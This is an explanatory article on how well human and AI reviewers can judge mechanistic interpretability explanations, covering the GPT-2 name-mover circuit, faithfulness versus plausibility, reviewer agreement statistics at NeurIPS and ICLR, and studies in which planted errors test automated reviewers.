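# Automated review of mechanistic explanations: what AI graders can and cannot validate

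## Mechanistic explanations, and the difference between plausible and faithful

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. A *mechanistic explanation* is a claim about what a component of a network computes and how it contributes to what the network does, for example that one component detects a repeated name and another copies a name to the output. Researchers used to write and check these explanations by hand. Current methods can extract millions of candidate components from one large network, far more than people can inspect, so language models now write many of the explanations and other language models grade them. An AI system that judges a research claim is an *automated reviewer*. How far anyone can rely on its verdicts depends on whether it can tell an explanation that is true of the network from one that only sounds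 right. Human peer review has faced a similar problem for much longer, so it is a natural standard of comparison.

### Inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on a list of numbers. A single unit in a layer is a *neuron*, and the number it produces on a given input is its *activation*. "Activation" also refers to the whole list of numbers that a larger part of the network produces. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, so researchers often work with *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that they take to stand for one concept each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for the term, requiring that a feature's strength predict the presence of the concept and that the feature causally affect how the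 concept shows up in the network's behaviour. A common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers at each token's position. Each layer adds its output to those numbers. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, which researchers call attending, and brings in information mostly from the positions with the most weight. A *circuit* is a set of connected components, such as heads, that together carry out a task.

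### The name mover

One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. If a sentence opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues with "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads and sorted them into seven groups by role. In outline, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the *name movers* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of three name movers. The model is tiny by present standards, but the right answer is a single token, which makes it easy to score. This is partly why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task as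 a test case.

"Head 9.9 is a name mover" sounds like one statement. It contains at least four, and they get steadily harder to establish.

The explanation implies at least that the head matters to the output. Wang and colleagues tested this by running the network on one sentence but replacing a head's activation with the one from another sentence with unrelated names. They measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 all produced large drops. Yet when the researchers disabled all three together, the lead shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. So the head matters in the intact network, but the network can do the task without it.

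Another part of the claim is that the head attends to the right name on these prompts and copies it. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more a head attended to a name, the more it pushed the output towards that name. Wang and colleagues also simulated heads attending only to a single name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

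Whether the head does the same job on other inputs is harder to establish, because there is no limit to the inputs one could test. The original sentences all came from 15 templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that, on variants of the prompts, the circuit as a whole behaved unexpectedly while its heads kept their functions. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied a different task in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, namely how GPT-2 small gets from "The Chief Executive Officer" to "CEO". They found that head 9.9 was one of four heads, which they called letter movers, that attend mostly to the capital letter of the relevant word and copy it.

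That finding bears on the hardest assertion, that no rival account fits as well. "Name mover" and "letter mover" heads might both be doing a broader job, such as copying whichever token the earlier heads have singled out. On sentences about Mary and John, the narrow and broad accounts make the same predictions. Studying a head closely may not reveal a second job either. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes all 144 heads of GPT-2 small from the ten most prominent features of each, but cautions that a head can appear to have a single role when it has several.

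In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation passed the field's own tests. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and several algorithms matched the internals. Nobody can list every candidate for GPT-2 small, so researchers can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of.

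### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader and what they already believe. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

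Another explanation of how the network completes the drink sentence is that it represents John as the giver and Mary as the receiver, and head 9.9 outputs the receiver. This is plausible because it matches how a person would describe the sentence and predicts the right answer. But the circuit that Wang and colleagues found relies on spotting the repeated name, so they wrote sentences that should make it fail. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John gives a bottle of milk to someone whose name the network must supply. Both names now occur twice, but the giver and receiver are the same. On such sentences the network preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did no harm. This evidence suggests that the giver-and-receiver explanation is at best a small part of the truth.

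The same circuit also has an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the correct name and then lower its score. A reader without context would suspect a sign error, but the experiments support the claim. Wang and colleagues can only speculate that such heads help the network avoid confident mistakes.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Because the argument depends on what the judge knows, it applies equally to a language model that reads the same text. It applies much less to a judge who can run experiments.

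They are equally wary of using an explanation's usefulness as a measure of its faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, but none of the explanations would describe what the model did.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* over some range of inputs to the extent that the state *s*ᵢ it implies at each layer *i* closely matches the network's actual activation *x*ᵢ. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs agree.

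The best-known number about the Mary-and-John circuit is a behavioural measure. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average, and left the network's other components unchanged, the circuit kept 87% of the right name's lead. A smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push the right name down came even closer to the full network's performance, although it leaves out parts that the network uses. Matching outputs is therefore evidently a weak test of whether an explanation correctly describes what happens inside the network.

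Faithfulness comes in degrees on either definition. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather know how faithful it is, for which tasks and on which inputs. A reviewer who answers only "faithful" or "unfaithful" leaves out this information.

### A judge that sees only text

Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but focus less on whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. Automated grading can reward persuasiveness in the same way, through the scores it gives. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) developed a method for explaining why language models give false answers, and used a language model to score its explanations against those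 of rival methods. Their method had the highest average score, 0.71, compared with 0.23 for explanations based on attention weights.

Under its instructions, the judge gives each explanation a "faithfulness" score from 0 to 10. Up to 4 points are for identifying the parts of the prompt that drove the answer, and up to 2 are for being specific and free of contradiction. The remaining 4 are for "mechanistic plausibility", which requires a plausible internal reason for the output and "a coherent causal story" linking evidence to output. The judge receives the prompt, the model's output and the explanation. (According to the paper's main text, it also receives the correct answer, but the printed instructions have no slot for it.) It does not receive activations and cannot intervene on the model. The instructions include a warning that faithfulness is "not about writing a persuasive story", but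 the judge has little besides the story's persuasiveness on which to base a score.

One of the paper's examples suggests how this can go wrong. The model was told that the capital of Chad had just been renamed Canberra, then asked whether the capital of Chad was named Canberra. It answered "No." The explanation was based on real-world geography, and the judge gave it 2.15 out of 10 for disregarding the premise in the prompt. But a model that disregarded the premise and relied on real-world geography would also answer "No." The explanation may therefore have been correct, and the judge had no way to check.

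### What a reviewer may have to go on

A reviewer of the claim about head 9.9 could have a good deal more than this. The possibilities run roughly as follows.

- The written text. A *text-only reviewer*, human or AI, can check whether the argument hangs together and whether the reported numbers support it.
- Predictions of the network's activity. A model known as a *scorer* reads the explanation and predicts on which new sentences the head will be active, and the actual activations show how good the predictions were.
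- Earlier human findings, in this case the published circuit. A match may prove little, since GPT-5 can recite this circuit from memory, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) records.
- The code and data. With these a reviewer can rerun the copying test and see whether the 95% comes out again.
- The network itself, which allows a reviewer to disable the head, write new sentences and try out rival accounts.

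An *LLM judge*, meaning a language model with a prompt that asks for a rating or a verdict, can work with any of these.

### Measuring the reviewer

Reviewers also need to be tested, for both reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A judge that scores one explanation 8 on ten occasions is reliable. *Validity* is how well a measurement tracks what it is supposed to measure. If the judge gave that 8 because the explanation was long, its scores are reliable but not valid.

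Bhatia and colleagues had five language models score 100 explanations and reported a kappa of 0.85, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the scores are reliable, but it doesn't show whether they are valid, because five models that favor the same kinds of explanations would agree just as well.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average scores of the five models correlated at 0.92 with a separate faithfulness metric, which Bhatia and colleagues take as proof that the metric works. But that metric is based partly on agreement with the model's own written reasoning, which may itself be unfaithful. A correlation can also be high when the scores themselves differ. If one reviewer gives three papers 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 even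 though the second reviewer scores every paper three points higher.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) can catch this. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items scored. For the two reviewers above, differences between the papers contribute a variance of 4 and the gap in severity between the reviewers contributes 4.5, so the ICC is 4 divided by 8.5, or about 0.47. (Some versions of the ICC ignore severity and would give 1 here, so it matters which version a study reports.)

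For yes-or-no verdicts, the useful measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of a reviewer's success rates on true and false explanations. If 90 out of 100 explanations are true and a reviewer approves all 100, it is right 90% of the time but catches none of the false ones. Its success rates are 100% on the true explanations and 0% on the false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as expected from a coin toss.

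## How far reviewers agree with one another

For most research claims, nobody knows the right answer independently of the reviewer, so nobody can check whether the reviewer is right. It is much easier to check whether two reviewers agree. Their rate of agreement also limits how accurate they can be, because when two reviewers reach opposite verdicts on the same paper, at least one is wrong. Most of the evidence on human reviewers, and much of the evidence on automated ones, is about agreement.

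### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice put a sample of its submissions through two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's program chairs. They drew about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers randomly into two groups. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both groups had the expertise they needed. The committees worked independently, and authors wrote a separate reply to each. The conference took any paper that either committee wanted. In 2021 the organisers repeated the exercise on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

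| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random verdicts | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The two committees disagreed on only a quarter of papers, but they would often have agreed by chance because both rejected most of what they read. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and by that measure the committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

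Committees agree less often about accepted papers than the overall figure suggests. In 2014 the two committees made 87 acceptances between them, and in only 44 of these did the other committee also accept the paper. In 2021 the figure was 198 out of 401. A second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A committee choosing at random would reject about three quarters, so an acceptance carries some information. The committees agreed more often about rejections. Of the 123 papers that one committee rejected in 2014, the other accepted 22, or 18%.

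Cortes and Lawrence also asked where the disagreement came from. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer is, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances of the three parts, from a fit to about 6,000 scores, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The ICC is therefore 1.28 divided by 2.79, or 0.46, if differences in generosity count as disagreement, and 0.50 if they don't. Reviewers disagree mostly about which papers are good. Differences in generosity, which a conference can correct by rescaling the scores, explain little of the disagreement.

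Averaging several reviewers should cancel out some of their personal opinion. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated committees of three, a second committee also accepted 63% of the papers the first had accepted, compared with about half in the real experiment. The gap is within the experiment's margin of error, but discussion among reviewers on the same committee could plausibly explain it. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that a model of this type treats any convergence during discussion as information about the paper, and so makes committees look more consistent than they are.

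Agreement is no higher at journals. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17.

### Noise at ICLR

Another machine learning conference, ICLR, publishes its reviews, so researchers can estimate how often a second committee would decide differently without convening one. Huang used the final scores of papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of them, with no robust trend over the period. The method somewhat overstated agreement for committees of four reviewers when tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

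Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used the scores reviewers gave before authors replied and discussion began. The estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. In simulations, rerunning the 2023 conference with fresh reviewers reproduced 56% of the accepted list, and rerunning the 2027 conference reproduced 47%. Accepting papers at random would have reproduced 32%.

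The drop in reliability between 2023 and 2025 probably came from papers being harder to tell apart rather than from careless reviewing. The variance among the scores of a single paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so reviewers disagreed about as much as before. The estimated variance between papers fell proportionally much more, from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers received clearly high ratings. In 2027 the conference also had a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper, and in the simulations these two changes caused most of that year's drop in reliability.

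An agreement figure depends on the items and the rating scale as well as on the reviewers. For example, an AI judge grading mechanistic explanations may agree well with experts on a test set that mixes excellent explanations with very poor ones, then agree poorly on a set in which every explanation is fairly good, even though it is no worse at judging.

### Language models against scientists

The largest comparison of LLM judges with experts, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concerns hypotheses. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract the puzzle each one addressed. They then had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the puzzle without seeing the preprint authors' own. Each participating author rated five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty,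 feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Three LLM judges released in 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) rated hypotheses using the same rubric and scale. None of their ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any dimension. The correlations were highest for the probability of being true, the dimension closest to what a reviewer of a mechanistic explanation has to judge. Of the three judges, o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, had the highest correlations. Giving a judge a persona based on the scientist's own ideas helped slightly in most settings.

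The judges also put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists were often harsh. Explicitly encouraging the judges to give extreme scores widened the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Bunching makes a judge nearly useless for rejecting weak ideas, though it doesn't in itself lower a correlation. It also produces ties. Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses that a scientist had rated differently and checked whether a judge's ratings put them in the same order. The three judges matched the scientist's order on 30% to 55% of pairs, depending on the judge and the dimension. A tie matches neither order, which helps explain how a judge could score below 50%.

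When the researchers instead asked the judges to compare two hypotheses directly, the judges agreed with the scientists on 53–61% of pairs. However, the judges' preferences shifted when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

Another test compared the judges' ratings of AI-written hypotheses with their ratings of the authors' own. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Nobody asked the authors to rate their own hypotheses, so there are no human ratings for comparison, and the AI-written ones could conceivably be more novel. But if the gap reflects a preference for AI-written hypotheses, a preference of this size would be a serious problem in the automated grading of AI-written explanations.

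Training on expert ratings improved results. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. On ratings not used in training, the biology version was right on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. As a human benchmark, the researchers used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, in which two independent reviewers ranked a pair of papers in the same order 61.0% of the time.

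The trained model beats that benchmark on most measures, but a single model for all fields reached only 57% on feasibility in biology and 59% in chemistry. The benchmark also comes from a different task, since conference reviewers were scoring other people's papers and the scientists were comparing ideas about their own work. It is not very demanding either, as the untrained Deep Research model reached 61% on both novelty and probability when it compared hypotheses directly.

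The judges in this study are old by the field's standards. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), a smaller study of whole papers, used three newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model reviewed 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which the conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and accepted 100 as talks. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. None could distinguish talks from posters, although the human ratings clearly did.

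That comparison favours the human reviewers, because the conference's decision-makers could see their ratings. The models' use of the scale is more informative. No model gave a score at either end of the 0–10 scale, and Gemini's median rating for rejected papers was 6, the same as the human median for accepted papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were much closer to the human reviewers on rejected papers, so evidently not all current models are lenient.

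### Automated reviews at live conferences

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried automated reviewing on real submissions for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote a clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The system reviewed each paper in stages, with separate checks of its evaluations and its correctness, for example, and could run short Python programs and search the web. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers, so the pilot does not directly measure how far the system's verdicts agree with human ones.

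In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. In written comments, the most frequent complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

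These survey results are impressions from people who chose to respond, and authors were more favourable than committee members. The survey cannot show whether a respondent who credited a review with finding an error was right or just found the criticism convincing. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

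*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 that compared two policies for human reviewers. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to evaluate papers or draft reviews. Among papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy.

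The policy made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Among the 940 papers that had reviews from both kinds of randomly assigned reviewer, the average scores differed by 0.002. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

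Using a language model may still affect a reviewer's judgement. The permissive policy prohibited reviewers from delegating that judgement to the model, and compliance with both policies was poor. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. Average scores could also stay the same even if reviewers became more or less likely to agree about individual papers.

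Poor compliance with the ban also makes human reviews harder to use as a yardstick. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through a classifier of AI-generated text. It labelled only 48% as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% among those assigned to the permissive policy. Such classifiers make mistakes, and they can flag text that a person wrote and a model only polished. Even so, some of the agreement between "human" reviewers in 2026 may come from two people having consulted the same model.

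### Human agreement as a standard

Researchers often ask whether an automated reviewer agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This is a weak standard when people agree poorly, and researchers can work out how weak.

Suppose that every reviewer's score combines a part that all reviewers share and a personal part that is unrelated across reviewers. If two reviewers' scores correlate at *ρ*, each reviewer's scores correlate with the shared part at √*ρ*. Arbuzov and colleagues put *ρ* at 0.19 for ICLR 2027, so √*ρ* is about 0.44. An automated reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the humans' personal opinions will agree with a human reviewer as well as another human does once its scores also correlate with the shared part at 0.44, because 0.44 × 0.44 is about 0.19. At that level, its scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the shared part.

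Exceeding human agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a system can do it just by leaving out individual reviewers' quirks. A system that perfectly captured what reviewers' judgments have in common would correlate at 0.44 with any single reviewer, more than double the figure for two humans. This may be part of how Bao and colleagues' trained model passed its benchmark.

The calculation also makes the result for the untrained judges harder to interpret. Generally only one scientist rated each hypothesis, so nobody knows how well two scientists would have agreed. If two scientists' ratings correlated at 0.19, the best possible judge could reach only 0.44, and 0.35 would be respectable. If they correlated at 0.5, the limit would be 0.71, and the judges would be far below it. The judges' bunched ratings and sensitivity to wording are firmer evidence against them than the correlations.

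The discussion so far treats the part of their judgment that reviewers share as a measure of quality, but reviewers can share a bias as easily as an insight. If they all like polished prose, and polish correlates at 0.44 with their shared view, then scores from a program that measures only polish will agree with theirs as well as theirs agree with one another. In a starker example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that chose papers by counting references would be perfectly consistent without learning whether the papers were any good.

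Arbuzov and colleagues studied a more realistic case, the way ICLR reviewers revise their scores. In 2025, the correlation between two recorded scores of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the papers. To isolate the effect of alignment, the researchers simulated reviewers who learned nothing new about the paper but changed their scores as real ones had, given their starting score and its distance from the others. In the simulation, the correlation rose to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The researchers knew which papers were best because they had assigned each one's quality. Real discussion may well do better, since it can correct a reviewer's mistake, but a rise in agreement is not enough to show that it has.

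### Models that agree with themselves

Language models look much more consistent than people when the test is whether they repeat their own verdicts. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments with four models: OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They generated reviews of conference papers, then had a model with access to those reviews compare the papers in pairs to produce a rating for each. They counted the top quarter as accepted. When they ran the same model twice, its two sets of decisions differed on fewer papers than the human committees' decisions did at NeurIPS.

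Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method gives a more reliable signal of a paper's quality than human review does, which is defensible in the narrow sense of reliability. They also report that papers with higher ratings were more likely to have been accepted by the real conferences, so the ratings are not arbitrary.

But running one model twice is a much easier test than the NeurIPS experiment, in which the second committee consisted of different people with different expertise and tastes. Comparing models from different companies is a closer equivalent, and the results were mixed. Many of these pairs disagreed less than the human committees did, but some disagreed on more than 37.5% of the papers, the rate expected if each model had selected a quarter of them at random. If two models each give stable verdicts and contradict each other that often, at least one of them is consistently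 measuring something other than quality.

Consistency can even be a drawback when some errors are inevitable. Cortes and Lawrence argue that variation between reviewers may stop a conference from discriminating against the same type of paper every time. An author misjudged by one committee can submit elsewhere and reach reviewers with different blind spots. But if a single model grades every explanation of a network, running it again will return the same low score for any kind of explanation it undervalues.

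## How many planted errors reviewers find

To test reviewers' accuracy rather than their agreement, researchers put a known error into a paper, send the paper out for review and measure the *detection rate*, the share of reviewers who report the error. Because the researchers wrote the error themselves, they know the right answer without relying on another reviewer's opinion.

The kind of error planted determines what the test measures. Suppose a paper reports that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover and gives the original study's evidence. Someone could add a sentence to the conclusion saying that the network cannot complete the drink sentence without its three name movers. A careful reader would catch this, because the paper also reports an experiment in which the network completed it without them. Someone could instead change 9.9 to 9.8 in every sentence, table and caption. The paper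 would then describe the wrong head without contradicting itself. A model that had memorised the published circuit might still detect the error. If the circuit were newly discovered, a reviewer with only the text would have no evidence of the error, but anyone with access to the network could find it quickly.

A reader could catch most of the planted errors in the studies below from the text or from general knowledge of the field. The detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers find mistakes like a wrong head number, or bugs that appear only when someone runs the code.

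### Human reviewers

In 1998, the medical researchers Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer spotted more than five, according to the review article *The Peer Review Process*. In a larger trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to receive training or not. The reviewers worked on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes from the available trials that training may slightly improve error detection.

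These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has already found three serious errors in a paper has little reason to list the other six.

Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team planted a blatant error in one paper, a less obvious one in another and an extremely subtle one in a third. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025), 54 reviewers made no comment on the sections with the blatant error, 19 believed that part was sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". These add up to 74, so the newspaper's account is missing five reviewers. The 54 may not have read the sections closely, but the 19 evidently judged them and were wrong. GPT-4, a language model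 from 2023, could identify some flaws.

### Breaking a paper's logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automated reviewers notice when a paper's claims no longer follow from its evidence. A text-only reviewer of a mechanistic explanation has much the same job. Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper as a hierarchy in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, the paper's claimed contribution. A finding is sound only if everything beneath it is sound and supports it.

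They started with 133 accepted papers from conferences on AI and language processing. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the hierarchy from each paper and ranked the findings by importance. It then made up to three damaged copies of the paper, each with a different break in the logic:

- In one copy it changed a *finding*. It turned a correlation into a cause, reversed the direction of a causal claim, or removed a condition on which the claim depended.
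- In another it changed a *conclusion* by adding a result that the experiments had never produced. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of maths problems, and the damaged copy also boasted of a 7% gain.
- In another it changed a *result* so that the conclusion no longer followed, for example by lowering a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

The model also edited related passages so the text still read naturally. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness.

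An automated review can change when a paper's wording changes, even if the content stays the same. Dycke and Gurevych therefore also made 540 harmless copies, for example with British instead of American spelling or with captions moved. Each automated reviewer reviewed the original and the altered copies, and the researchers compared each altered copy's review with the original's on three measures: how many comments concerned the paper's logic, what share of statements were positive, and what score the review gave. If a reviewer detects broken logic, these measures should change more for the 391 damaged copies than for the harmless ones.

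The difference was not statistically significant for any of the 12 automated reviewers on any measure. The reviewers included general models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, a system of several cooperating agents, and two models specially trained on peer reviews.

To check that the method could register a success, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer, which they called the oracle. It paraphrased an existing review, and for damaged copies it added a comment about the planted error and lowered the score. They then measured the size of each reviewer's response as

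*z* = |*D* − *H*| / *σ*

where *D* is the average change after damaging edits, *H* is the average change after harmless ones, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. Averaged over the three measures, *z* was 1.70 for the oracle and 0.13 for the best real reviewer.

The oracle is easier to detect than a real reviewer would be, because it mentions every error and its reviews are otherwise paraphrases of one another. Real automated reviews vary far more. When Dycke and Gurevych compared the points made in reviews of the original and of harmless copies, the overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical. With that much variation, the experiment might not detect a reviewer that caught one error in five. It is good evidence that broken logic barely affects the typical review from these models, but it can't show that they never notice it.

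### Looking for the error itself

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used 115 papers from the same collection and checked directly whether each review identified the planted error. They gave a language model the weaknesses listed in the review and a description of the error, and it judged whether any of the weaknesses identified the error.

Fang and colleagues compared their own system, ProReviewer, with three systems that rely on prompts alone and use a model with 397 billion parameters. ProReviewer is a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and notes. Every strength or weakness in its final review must cite entries in the log.

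| Detection rate | Findings | Conclusions | Results | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 27% | 29% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 27% | 26% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 10% | 26% | 20% | 19% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 20% | 16% | 15% |

Other systems trained specifically for reviewing caught between 2% and 17%. ProReviewer's figure, the highest, may be slightly too high. People checked a sample of the judging model's decisions and found that 88% of the detections it had counted were real. If the judging model missed no real detections, ProReviewer's figure would fall to about 24%.

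Fang and colleagues also inspected 150 errors that ProReviewer had missed, 50 of each type. In about half of the cases with an altered result, the system had not checked the number against the table or figure. In one of these cases, a changed table entry meant that the paper's method no longer beat the competing method, but the system logged the text's claim of an improvement as supported.

Reversed causes were the hardest errors to find. They accounted for 12 of the 50 missed findings, and the reviews alluded to only three of those, and only vaguely. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound reasonable, so a reader has to work out from the experiment's design which one it supports. This weakness matters more when reviewing mechanistic explanations than when reviewing most papers, because mechanistic explanations are causal claims.

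ProReviewer often noticed altered conclusions without reporting them. In 44% of a sample of missed cases, it recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the final review in favour of other complaints, such as missing comparisons. If that sample is typical, ProReviewer noticed about 59% of the faulty conclusions and reported 27%. Detection rates therefore depend on what a reviewer chooses to mention as well as what it notices, and the same is presumably true of human reviewers.

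### Stronger models

The most capable models of the first half of 2026 did much better on other tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. Given 978 lines of instructions on what to check, they caught 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3%, respectively. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions caught 81.1% of the errors in the machine learning papers, the highest rate in the study.

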